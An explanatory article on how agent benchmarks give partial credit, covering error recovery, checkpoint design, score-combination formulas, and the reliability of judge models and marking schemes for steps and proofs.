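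On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, while the newer and stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9%. Sonnet 4.5 still recovered more often when Duan and colleagues compared the two models on the same tasks.

Rahman and colleagues report a much lower figure. In their runs, agents recovered from a first mistake 30.5% of the time and never detected it 38.5% of the time. But they count only mistakes that take the agent off any path to a solution, and they count a recovery only if the agent then completes the whole task. Duan and colleagues count a recovery if the agent resolves that particular error. An agent that reopens the right web page and later fails for another reason has recovered only by Duan and colleagues' definition.

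Feedback from the environment made a large difference in the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes on their own but recovered because the environment exposed those mistakes. Agents working in a terminal more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck.

Recovery also changes the arithmetic of long tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* replaces the $p^n$ model with three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. At each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$, and a contaminated run either recovers with probability $r$ or fails for good with probability $b$. A contaminated run therefore gets back to clean before it fails with probability

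$$\frac{r}{r+b}$$

An agent that gets 95% of steps right has $q = 0.05$. If it never recovers from an error, it has a 36% chance of finishing 20 steps clean, as in the simple model. With $r = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the chance is 72%. Two agents that make errors equally often can therefore have very different success rates.

### What recovery and collapse do to a score

Consider three invented runs of ten steps, where a tick means that the agent had the correct result at that step.

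| Run | Results in order | Steps before the first error | Share of correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | ✓✓✗✗✓✓✓✓✓✓ | 2/10 | 8/10 |
| Slips repeatedly | ✓✗✓✗✓✗✓✗✓✓ | 1/10 | 6/10 |
| Collapses | ✓✓✓✓✓✓✗✗✗✗ | 6/10 | 6/10 |

A score that stops at the first error ranks the collapsed run highest, although it is the only one that ends with a wrong result. The other two get no credit for anything after their first mistake. The share of correct results treats the run that recovers more fairly, but it ignores order, so it doesn't distinguish repeated slips from a collapse. A tester could distinguish them by looking at the step right after each error. The agent that slipped repeatedly got that step right all four times, while the one that collapsed never did.

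Averaging over many runs can hide a collapse in the same way. Chen and colleagues point to Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failures and rarely recovered, so an average score would not describe either kind of run well.

Sinha and colleagues' marking rule avoids penalizing a model twice for one wrong total, but taken literally, it penalizes a model for correcting that total. In the earlier example, the total was 60 instead of 50, and the next word was worth 5. If the model notices the error and writes the true total, 55, it has changed the total by −5 instead of +5, so the turn counts as wrong under the rule. Anyone who adapts this rule for agents should accept 55 as well as 65.

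Giving a fixed bonus for every repair would also be a mistake, because one unrepaired error can be enough to spoil the result, however many others the agent has fixed. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from all their errors, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. The comparison is slightly biased against partial recovery, because a run needs at least two errors to be in that group.

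## How is a task divided into sub-tasks, and how are their scores combined?

To give partial credit for sub-tasks, a tester has to decide which intermediate results to check and how to combine the checks into one score. Either decision can greatly change an agent's score even when the agent's work is the same.

### Where checkpoints come from

Designers usually take checkpoints from a known solution, from the final state that the task requires, or from the wording of the instruction.

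In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ten hacking exercises that people had already solved and described publicly. They turned each description into a sequence of yes-or-no milestones and scored an agent by the number it reached. Agents had finished none of the exercises in preliminary tests, so pass/fail scores would have shown little. The ten models' average milestone scores ranged from 5% to 35%.

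If the milestones come from one known solution, an agent that solves the task another way may miss them. Al-Kaswan and colleagues defined milestones by results, so an agent could use any tool to reach them, and each of their exercises had a single route. They say that an exercise with several routes would need a separate sequence of milestones for each. A tester could then score the run against every sequence and keep the highest score, but that covers only the routes somebody has thought of. Published solutions can also skip steps, which leaves gaps in the milestones.

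Checking the final state lets an agent complete a task by any sequence of steps. *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 120 PowerPoint editing tasks and scores them with programs that compare the original file with the edited one. The drawback is that work that doesn't change the file earns no points. For example, an agent that finds the right image but runs out of time before inserting it gets no credit for finding it.

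*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into checkpoints based largely on the task's instruction. Its benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic on the web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The instructions average about 200 words and specify most of what the result must contain. One task is to make a presentation on the history of video games for 12-year-olds. Its checkpoints are the title slide, the content slides, the summary slide and the pictures, each with four to eight checks. The average task has about six checkpoints and 25 checks.

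Most of these checks apply to the finished product, but some apply to the process. A model may reproduce a fact from its training without looking it up, so KNOWS also checks whether the information could have come from the pages the agent visited. It doesn't require particular pages, so the agent can choose its sources.

Writing checks like these is slow. Gill and colleagues estimate that each task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work. Language models can draft the checklists, with mixed results discussed in the next section.

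The designer also has to decide how finely to divide the work. One PowerPoint task asks the agent to replace the word "Liability" with "Debt" throughout a presentation. The first draft of the check only tested whether "Liability" was gone, so an agent that replaced 19 of 20 instances would have scored the same as one that replaced none. Human reviewers changed the check to measure the share of instances replaced. Finer checks can reveal more progress, but they can also give too much weight to whichever part of a task is easiest to split.

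### Two rules from 2024

To compare the rules for combining checks, suppose an agent has to make a three-slide presentation, and each slide is a checkpoint. The title slide has six checks, for details such as wording, font and colour. The picture slide has two, for the picture and its credit. The summary slide also has two, for recapping the main ideas and inviting questions. The agent makes a perfect title slide (6 of 6 checks), adds the right picture without a credit (1 of 2), and never makes the summary slide (0 of 2).

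Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced a score called the progress rate. They divide a task into $K$ subgoals, and a function $f$ gives 1 if the environment matches a subgoal and 0 otherwise. The progress rate at time $t$ is the largest share of subgoals matched so far:

$$r_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k)$$

Here $s_i$ is the state of the environment after action $i$, and $g_k$ is a subgoal. For example, the task of putting a clean egg in the microwave has four subgoals: open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the agent's progress rate from 0 to 0.25. For some tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, Ma and colleagues instead measure how closely the current state resembles the target.

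The presentation scores 0.33 if its subgoals are the three slides and 0.70 if they are the ten checks. Because the formula takes a maximum, the agent would keep that score even if it then deleted everything. The progress rate therefore records well how far the agent got but is a poor measure of what the user receives. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) goes further by taking the best result from several attempts at the same task, after a judge model has marked the subgoals.

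Ma and colleagues labeled the subgoals by hand and edited about 5% of the problems so that each had only one valid sequence of subgoals. The agent could still take detours between subgoals. In one of the environments they adapted, a set of simulated science experiments, they replaced the existing subgoal labels because the subgoals were sparse and unevenly weighted.

To test the score, four of the authors rated the progress of 60 runs on each of eight kinds of task, without seeing the automatic scores. Their average rating correlated with the progress rate at above 0.95 on every kind of task. This agreement is strong, although the raters had also designed the score.

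The progress rate often separated weak models better than the success rate did. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b completed 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. On simulated online shopping, however, the progress rate separated models less well than the success rate. GPT-4 completed 39.0% of those tasks and the much weaker Vicuna-13b completed 21.9%, but their progress rates were 76.5% and 73.3%. This is probably because a product can match most of the shopper's requirements and still be the wrong one.

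Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, combined partial credit with a bonus for finishing. Their 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company, and each checkpoint is worth a number of points that depends on its importance. The score is

$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{total points}} + 0.5 \cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. With one point per check, the presentation scores $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. An unfinished task always scores below 0.5, however close the agent came, and finishing it raises the score to 1.

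This bonus makes the average score hard to read as a measure of progress. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned about 48% of the available points overall, and about 26% of the points on the tasks it failed. That last figure measures how far the failed runs got, and it can't be read directly from the average score.

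### Four ways to count the same checks

KNOWS reports four scores for every agent, all calculated from the same checks. Suppose a task has $C$ checkpoints, and checkpoint $j$ has $S_j$ checks, of which $k_j$ pass. The success rate is 1 only if every check passes. The other three are

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} \mathbb{1}[k_j = S_j], \qquad \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} \frac{k_j}{S_j}, \qquad \frac{\sum_j k_j}{\sum_j S_j}$$

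where $\mathbb{1}[k_j = S_j]$ is 1 if checkpoint $j$ passes all its checks and 0 otherwise. In order, these are the share of checkpoints fully passed, the average completion of a checkpoint, and the share of all checks passed.

| Score | Calculation for the presentation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Three checks fail | 0 |
| Checkpoints fully passed | (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 | 0.33 |
| Average checkpoint completion | (6/6 + 1/2 + 0/2) / 3 | 0.50 |
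| Share of all checks | (6 + 1 + 0) / (6 + 2 + 2) | 0.70 |

The score of 0.70 is high because the title slide has six of the ten checks. If the designer had written two checks for each slide, the same work would have scored 0.50. Averaging by checkpoint removes this effect, but it treats all three slides as equally important, which they may not be.

A threshold can turn these differences back into a pass or a fail. *AgencyBench* (2026) grades an agent's work from 0 to 10 and counts a task as passed if it scores at least 60%. Under that threshold, the presentation would pass if scored by the share of checks and fail if scored by average checkpoint completion, although it has no summary either way.

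In the KNOWS results, checkpoint size has the opposite effect. Every agent's share of checks passed was lower than its average checkpoint completion, so agents did worse on checkpoints with more checks. The choice of score also changed a ranking, though the margins were small. GPT-5.5, working only from a text description of the screen, fully passed 20.6% of checkpoints, while Claude Opus 4.7, which also saw screenshots, fully passed 16.7%. On average checkpoint completion, Opus 4.7 was slightly ahead, at 42.5% to 41.9%.

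The best system was Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. It fully passed 35.4% of checkpoints and had an average checkpoint completion of 70.0%, but it completed only 3 of the 110 tasks (2.7%). Gill and colleagues show one of its slide decks, which they consider practically unusable. The deck still scored 54% for average checkpoint completion and 59% for the share of checks passed. Its share of fully passed checkpoints, 14%, reflected its poor quality much better.

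### Weights chosen by hand

Counting checkpoints equally is also a choice of weights, so many designers set the weights deliberately. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) splits each of its 396 tasks into three to six sub-tasks and weights each one by how critical it is, with the weights adding up to 1. Its Graceful Degradation Score is the total weight of the sub-tasks the agent gets right. This is the same weighted average that *ClawForge* uses, with every sub-task marked either 1 or 0.

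One task is to fix a program that queries its database too often. The weights are 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for reducing the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests.

Under this rule, the presentation's score equals the weight the designer gave the title slide, the only slide the agent got fully right. The score is 0.20 if the title, picture and summary have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.50 if those weights are reversed. An agent that passes every sub-task another agent passes, plus at least one more, scores higher under any positive weights. But if each agent passes a sub-task that the other misses, their ranking can depend on the weights.

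A sub-task's weight can reflect its importance or its difficulty, and these may differ. In the Berkeley house-hunting example, sending the calendar invitations is easy, but the viewings won't happen without them. Difficulty is also hard to measure, as AISI's differing time estimates for its 32-step cyber range showed. *TheAgentCompany* sets its weights by importance, and someone who did not write the tasks checks that the weights are consistent. That should catch careless weights, but another team could still reasonably choose different ones.

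Weighted scores don't always reveal much about failed runs. Khanal and colleagues tested ten models, and on tasks that take a person at least two hours, the average score was 0.59 and the pass rate 53%. Since a successful run scores 1, the failed runs must have averaged only about 0.13. On tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, failed runs averaged about 0.20. Many of the failures came early. A quarter of GLM-4.5 Air's runs on the longest tasks, compared with 1% on the shortest, ended before the model had completed the first sub-task, so they had no finished sub-task to credit.

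Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, give equal weight to the process and the result. Their simulated customer-support and shopping tasks store data in fields, such as an account balance, and the score is

$$0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{steps completed}}{\text{total steps}} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{correct final fields}}{\text{total fields}}$$

An agent that completes nine of ten steps and gets four of five final fields correct scores 0.85. The score stays close to 1 because finishing earns no bonus. If the three slides count as steps and the ten checks as final fields, the presentation scores $0.5 \times 0.33 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.52$.

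Including the steps in the score gives some credit for work that never reached the final state, but it can again penalize an agent for taking a different valid route. If the ten steps come from one reference solution, an agent that gets every field right with a shortcut that uses only six of them scores 0.80.

### Critical requirements

Some requirements matter so much that simply adding up points for each one seems wrong. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of agents that gather information from the web, arranges its criteria in a tree and marks each one as critical or non-critical. It combines their scores using a method called gate-then-average. As Gandhi and colleagues describe it, a group of criteria scores 0 if any critical one scores 0. If all the critical ones score 1, the group gets the average score of its non-critical criteria.

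Gandhi and colleagues borrowed the tree for their PowerPoint tasks but rejected this gate because it often erased credit for real progress. In their example, the agent had to add a circle to a diagram and update a related diagram. It added the circle in the wrong place and did not update the other diagram. The gate gives this attempt 0, the same score as doing nothing.

Their replacement uses the average score of the critical criteria, $\bar{s}_{\text{crit}}$, and subtracts a penalty for failures on the non-critical ones, whose average is $\bar{s}_{\text{non}}$:

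$$s = \max\{0,\ \bar{s}_{\text{crit}} - \lambda(1 - \bar{s}_{\text{non}})\}, \qquad \lambda = 0.3$$

If all the criteria in a group are of the same type, the group's score is the plain average of their scores. The table applies both rules to the presentation, treating each slide as one criterion, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Slides marked as critical | Gate-then-average | PPT-Eval's rule |
|---|---|---|
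| Title | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Title and summary | 0 | 0.35 |
| Summary | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0.50 |

When the gate is open, only the non-critical criteria affect the score, so an agent that meets every critical requirement and none of the others gets 0, compared with 0.7 under PPT-Eval's rule (first row).

The new rule also stops an idle agent from earning credit for non-critical checks. Suppose a task has a critical check that the agent edited slide 5 and a non-critical check that it left the other slides alone. An agent that does nothing passes the second check, so a plain average would give it 0.5. PPT-Eval's rule gives it 0 because non-critical checks can only lower the score. However, the rule can still erase credit for progress. An agent that passes one of four critical checks and none of the non-critical ones scores 0.25 before the penalty and 0 after it.

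To test their scoring, Gandhi and colleagues had people make two to four attempts at each of 30 tasks, aiming for different levels of completion. The scores ranked the attempts much as people did, with a Kendall's $\tau_b$ of 0.77, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly. The scoring correctly categorized all the attempts with no progress, 44% of those with some progress, 62% of those with significant progress, and 89% of the perfect ones. The errors in the middle two categories often occurred because the score fell on the wrong side of the 0.5 boundary between them.

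These results support the scoring system as a whole, but they are weak evidence that the new formula is better than the gate. Both formulas give 0 when an agent has met none of the critical requirements and 1 when the work is perfect. They differ on partly completed work, which is where the scoring agreed least with people. The value of 0.3 for $\lambda$ was also chosen by hand. The gate may suit other tasks better. A later section considers whether a critical failure should ever override partial credit.

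### When one error fails several checks

The missing summary slide is a single mistake, but it fails two checks, one for recapping the main ideas and one for inviting questions, so the share of all checks passed falls by 0.2. Hand-chosen weights don't prevent one mistake from being counted twice. In the database task from *Beyond pass@1*, a bad fix would probably fail the test suite too, so the agent would lose 0.55 for a single error. In *AgentWorld*, a skipped step can lower the first half of the score and leave a wrong field that lowers the second.

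KNOWS records some of these cases. If a check can't run because an earlier one failed, such as a check on the position of text that doesn't exist, the evaluator labels it an "unmet dependency". Gill and colleagues describe these failures as cascades rather than independent errors. Such failures account for 78 of the 802 failed checks in their analysis of Comet, but all of them still count against the agent in the partial scores.

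The label also misses some repeated failures. Comet failed 124 checks on the structure of its documents, such as whether the right slides existed in the right order. Of these failures, 84 came from variants of a single task, where Comet had not produced the slide structure the instruction asked for. Leaving them out would raise its pass rate on structure checks from 61% to 83%. A developer who saw only the 61% might mistake a problem mostly with one task for a general weakness with structure.

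If the dependent checks were simply dropped, an agent could score higher by leaving out part of the task than by doing it badly. Without the two summary checks, the presentation would score 7/8, or 0.88, while counting the missing slide as one failure gives 7/9, or 0.78. Scoring by fully passed checkpoints also counts a checkpoint as one failure however many of its checks fail, but this helps only if the dependent checks are in the same checkpoint. In the video-game presentation, the content slides and their pictures are separate checkpoints, so a missing slide can fail both.

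None of these formulas accounts for dependence between checkpoints. *AgentBoard* orders its subgoals, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues order their milestones, but both just count how many the agent reached. *Mind2Web 2* lets designers mark criteria as sequential or parallel, which records their order but not whether a later result would have been right given the earlier one. A gate lets one failure override other results because the requirement is important, even if the failure had no effect on them.

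To account for dependence between checkpoints, a scorer would need a record of which earlier results each checkpoint relied on and what the agent should have produced from them. Without this, a scorer that adds up the correct turns in the sales report treats the inherited errors in turns 3 to 5 the same as new mistakes.

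## How reliably can a machine mark the parts?

The formulas in the last section assume each part is marked correctly. Expert markers are slow and expensive, so testers usually give the job to a judge model or a program, and both make mistakes. Researchers first measured those mistakes on the steps of mathematical solutions.

### Finding the first wrong step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels for individual steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to math problems. The labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a step that was technically valid but a poor idea. Lightman and colleagues then used the labels to train a model that estimates how likely each step is to be correct.

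They trained it only on the steps up to the first wrong one, for two practical reasons unrelated to whether the later steps deserve credit. First, this kept the comparison with training on whole-solution verdicts simple, because both methods then show that a mistake exists, and only the step labels show where. Second, it kept the amount of labeling work similar, because a labeler without an answer to check against has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

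The score for a whole solution was the product of its step probabilities. It estimated the chance that every step was correct, so it was not partial credit. A solution with twenty steps at 0.95 each scores 0.36, as in the $p^n$ model.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a model can find the first error in a solution. For each of 3,400 solutions, the judge model must identify the earliest wrong step or mark the solution as free of errors. The benchmark leaves steps after the first error unjudged because their correctness is debatable. For example, if a step finds $x = 2$ when $x$ should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong value.

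Labels of this kind support a simple partial score. If the first error is at step $k$ of $T$, the score is

$$\frac{k-1}{T}$$

The sales report again gets 1/5. As described earlier, this score gives an agent no credit for recovering. It also depends on how the solution is divided into steps. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions used many tiny paragraphs and others a few long ones, so they had a language model redivide them all before labeling.

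Tchuindjo and Khattab (2026), in *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, avoided counting steps by measuring length. If step $i$ has length $\ell_i$, their score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \ell_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell_k}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ell_i}$$

Suppose five steps have lengths of 100, 20, 30, 30 and 20 words, and the second is wrong. The length-based score is 110/200, or 0.55, while $(k-1)/T$ is 0.20. A long first step isn't necessarily a large share of the work, so the length-based score is distorted too.

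Models were imprecise at predicting this score directly. With a detailed prompt, GPT-5 reached a concordance of 0.69 with the true scores, where 1 means perfect agreement. NeoBERT, a small model trained for the task, reached 0.01 because it gave nearly every solution a similar score.

### When the markers disagree about what an error is

Finding the first error is hard for people too. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise and gave them reference solutions. They kept a solution only if three annotators agreed on the result, adding a fourth and fifth if needed, and still discarded about 30% of the solutions. Even among the faulty solutions they kept from the hardest problem set, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8%. The published test therefore contains the clearer cases, and a judge is probably less accurate on solutions in general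 than on the test.

Some disagreements come from different definitions of an error. The verifier in *LeanPRM* (2026) was trained on labels that mark the first step without a proper justification, whereas *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. The number of times the verifier flagged a step earlier than the reference label rose from 158 to 236 to 379 at three successive points in one training run. The verifier's developers think the different definitions explain most of its shortfall on *ProcessBench*, but they haven't tested this directly.

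The definition of an error can change the score $(k-1)/T$ a lot. If a ten-step solution has its first unjustified step at step 3 and its first invalid one at step 6, the score is 0.2 if unjustified steps count as errors and 0.5 if only invalid steps do.

A formal checker can also mislabel steps. *LeanPRM* gets its labels by translating each step into Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. In one published example, a step used a true fact correctly, but the translation named the corresponding library result in a form that Lean didn't accept, so *LeanPRM* labeled the step a misapplied theorem.

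### Marking every step of an agent's run

Agents' steps are harder to label than mathematical ones because some are reasonable attempts that lead nowhere. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 runs by five models using tools such as web search and customer-service systems, and had people label all 8,509 steps. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. For example, trying to open a valid web page that is down gets 0, while repeating a failed action unchanged gets −1.

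After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an independent part of the task. In the sales report, turn 1 gets +1 and turns 2 to 5 get −1, but the unrelated list of regional offices in turn 6 could get +1. This rule is stricter than the one in *BioPRM* (2026), a checker for biology protocols, where an early error doesn't automatically make unchanged later steps wrong.

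Two people labeled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Since most steps are correct, two careless labelers would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and the reported value of 0.767 means the labelers achieved about 77% of the possible improvement over chance agreement.

The labelers could also see labels suggested by three AI models, and this may have made their answers more alike. To check, Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 of the runs without suggestions. The new labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps. That is somewhat lower, but well above the 66.9% to 72.1% agreement between the final human labels and the three models, so the labelers weren't just copying the models.

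Fan and colleagues then tested 20 models as judges. The medians below are calculated from their published results.

| Measure | Best model | Median model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps given the same label as the human one | 81.6% | 67% |
| Runs with the first error correctly located | 65.8% | 49% |

The 67% is less impressive given that roughly 63% of all the steps were correct, according to the published label shares. A marker that gave every step +1 without reading it would have outscored eight of the 20 models.

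The best judge in both rows was Gemini 3 Flash with thinking switched on. The best open-source model labeled 68.5% of steps correctly. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. In the second row, even the best judge failed in about a third of the runs, either by giving the wrong position for the first error or by disagreeing with people about whether there was one. A tester using $(k-1)/T$ would have given many of those runs the wrong score.

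The strongest proprietary and open-source judges both gave too many +1 labels, so they would tend to give an agent too much credit. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, perhaps because a search that seems pointless may turn out to be useful ten steps later. Accuracy also fell on the longest quarter of the runs, where a tester most wants partial credit. It fell by 4 to 13 points for step labels and by 11 to 22 points for locating the first error.

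The share of correct steps can be a misleading score even when every step is labelled correctly. Of the five models that generated the runs, Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks. If one agent takes two good steps, makes a mistake and stops, it scores 2/3. If another takes five good steps, makes a mistake and then takes six more steps that depend on it, it scores only 5/12, although it got further. Counting the steps before the first error would rank the second agent higher.

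Fan and colleagues also tested whether the rule for dependent steps made judges' marks more useful in helping to choose the best of eight attempts at questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants. When they told the judges to mark every step independently instead, the success rate of the chosen attempts fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with one judge and from 58.5% to 52.8% with another, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with a third. These percentages all fit a set of 53 questions, so the changes amount to seven fewer successes, three fewer and two more. This is weak evidence for the rule, and it concerns choosing a successful attempt rather than giving fair credit to a failed one.

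### A checklist tied to evidence

A judge can check whether the agent met particular requirements, as in the sub-task scores of the last section, instead of deciding whether each step was a good idea. Writing those requirements by hand is slow, so in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) had a language model write them under fixed rules.

The model writes each task's checklist using only the instruction and the official verifier. It doesn't see any runs, their results or a reference solution, so it can't adapt the checklist to what a particular agent did or favour one known solution. Each item must quote the instruction word for word, and a program rejects an item if its quotation isn't in the instruction or it cites a nonexistent verifier test. The same fixed checklist then applies to every run of the task. For 87 tasks, the model produced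 713 items, between 4 and 15 per task, and existing verifier tests covered 82.3% of them.

A second model reads the log of a run and marks each item YES, NO or ABSTAIN. It may count only tool outputs and file contents as evidence, so an agent gets no credit for just saying that it saved a file. The model marks ABSTAIN when the log doesn't contain enough evidence to decide. The score is the number of YES items divided by the total number of YES and NO items.

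Leaving abstentions out of the score keeps missing evidence from counting as failure, but it can produce high scores from very little evidence. For example, a run with three YES items and six abstentions scores 3/3. Qin and colleagues therefore separately report the share of items the judge could decide.

The log can also look perfect when the result is wrong. In one run of a spreadsheet task, the log supported all nine items, but the official verifier rejected the saved file. A program therefore adds the verifier's verdict as a tenth item, which lowers the score from 9/9 to 9/10. Two other failed runs of the same task satisfied three and five items, so they scored 0.3 and 0.5.

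This endpoint item stops a failed run from getting full marks, but it has less effect on longer checklists. A failed run that satisfies every other item scores 4/5 (0.80) if there are four other items and 15/16 (0.94) if there are fifteen. *TheAgentCompany*'s formula, by contrast, keeps every unfinished run below 0.5.

If the verifier passes the run, the program also changes every item that a verifier test covers to YES. If the verifier fails the run, the program leaves the items unchanged, because the stored verdict doesn't show which requirement failed. A tester who can rerun the verifier and see its individual test results would have better evidence for most items than a judge reading the log.

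### What an AUC of 0.689 means

Qin and colleagues first tested whether the checklist score, without the verifier's verdict, was higher for runs that passed than for runs that failed. They measured this by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every passing run scored higher than every failing run.

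For example, suppose two passing runs score 1.0 and 0.8, and two failing runs score 0.9 and 0.5. There are four ways to pair a passing run with a failing one. The passing run scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

The checklist score distinguished passing runs from failing ones better than chance, with an AUC of 0.689. Given one run of each kind, it would still rank the failing run higher about 31% of the time, if ties are broken at random. AUC never compares two failed runs, so it doesn't measure whether a failed run that scores 0.6 achieved more than one that scores 0.4. An ordinary pass/fail score would have an AUC of 1 here, even though it gives no partial credit.

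When the same judge model gave each run a single overall mark from 0 to 10, the AUC was 0.619. Five generic questions used for every task did about equally well, at 0.613, so splitting the judgment into several questions doesn't seem to be enough by itself to improve on a single mark. In a paired comparison, the checklist beat the overall mark by 0.056 (95% confidence interval −0.002 to 0.118). The checklist is probably better, but the interval just includes zero.

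Comparison with human judgments is more relevant to partial credit. Five annotators assessed 96 runs from 12 tasks without seeing the automatic scores or the official results. When they preferred one of two runs of the same task, the checklist score matched their choice 73.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the overall mark. The checklist score's correlation with their progress ratings was only 0.382, though the overall mark's was lower, at 0.218.

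The annotators were also an imperfect standard. They often disagreed about overall progress, and they rated failing runs almost as highly as passing ones, at 7.88 and 8.86 out of 10. Like the judge, they saw only the log, which doesn't always show whether the final file is right. Adding the verifier's verdict to the checklist score lowered the score's agreement with the annotators' preferences from 73.0% to 65.6%, but this may only mean that the verdict contained information they lacked.

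### Hidden changes or noise?

Qin and colleagues used the checklist to study "skills", written instructions that teach an agent a procedure. They compared 1,946 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent had a skill. When the skill turned a failure into a pass, the median score rose by 0.227, and when it turned a pass into a failure, the median score fell by 0.222.

In 879 pairs, both runs failed, so a pass/fail score showed no change. With the skill, the checklist score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of these pairs (about 184) and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7% (about 164).

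Scoring noise probably doesn't explain most of these changes, since the threshold of 0.10 is well above the 0.037 that Qin and colleagues measured on retesting. But agents also vary from run to run. Two attempts without any skill could easily differ by one item in eight, which is more than 0.10, and chance differences would produce about as many rises as falls. The study shows that failed runs with the same pass/fail score often differ in the requirements they satisfy. Measuring how many of those differences the skills caused would require a comparison with pairs of runs under identical conditions.

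The judge gave consistent scores when it marked the same runs three times. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.615 with those from a different model, so the results depend on the choice of judge.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the judge was using the evidence. They replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible but wrong value for 218 items marked YES. The judge changed its mark to NO in 73.5% of cases and to ABSTAIN in 4.6%, but still accepted the item in the remaining 22%. This matters for early mistakes because an agent that retrieves profit instead of revenue also leaves a plausible but wrong value in the log.

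Some tasks leave more evidence in the log than others. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the passing run scored higher on the checklist in 40 of 69 pairs, lower in 2 and the same in 27. One failed attempt to set up a package server satisfied four of six items and scored 0.67, which gave a developer much more information than a zero would. On SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in real software, 58 of 74 pairs were tied. The judge abstained on 42.1% of the items because the logs often contained too little evidence.

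### Marking a proof out of seven

Mathematics competitions have long given partial credit for unfinished proofs, usually out of seven points. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could mark in the same way. Experts marked 435 proofs that three AI models had written for 145 competition problems, and judge models then marked the same proofs.

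Each problem has a marking scheme that lists the results that earn points, the observations that earn none, and the point deductions. One problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. Its scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three further stages, the last of which is proving a lemma. If the lemma's proof is flawed, the total is capped at 5. A student who earns the first 5 points and 1 of the 2 points for a flawed proof of the lemma therefore gets 5 points instead of 6.

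The schemes also handle problems with more than one solution, which troubled the designers of the agent tests discussed in the last section. Each route has its own chain of results, and the marker counts only the highest subtotal. A student who earns 3 points on an algebraic route and 4 on a geometric one gets 4, because adding the two would give full marks for two half-finished proofs. A result that both routes need counts only once.

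A language model wrote the marking schemes from the official solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them to be reasonable and of high quality. The experts complained that the schemes followed the official solutions too closely and sometimes gave points just for stating a lemma. The human markers could depart from a scheme when a proof used a valid method that the scheme didn't cover.

The scheme made a large difference to the judge models. The table gives results for OpenAI's o3, the most accurate overall.

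| What o3 received besides the problem and the proof | Average distance from the expert mark | Marks within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 49.5% |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% |

Taking the median of five marks reduced the average distance to 0.926 points and raised the share within one point to 77.7%. Two experts marking the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Marks with an average error of about one point in seven are useful for comparing groups of proofs, but for an individual proof, an error of that size could be the difference between a nearly complete argument and a seriously incomplete one.

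o3 agreed with the experts partly because it used the same marking scheme. When it used a new scheme that the same model had written from the same instructions, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. Neither scheme is necessarily better, but different reasonable ways of dividing the points lead to different marks.

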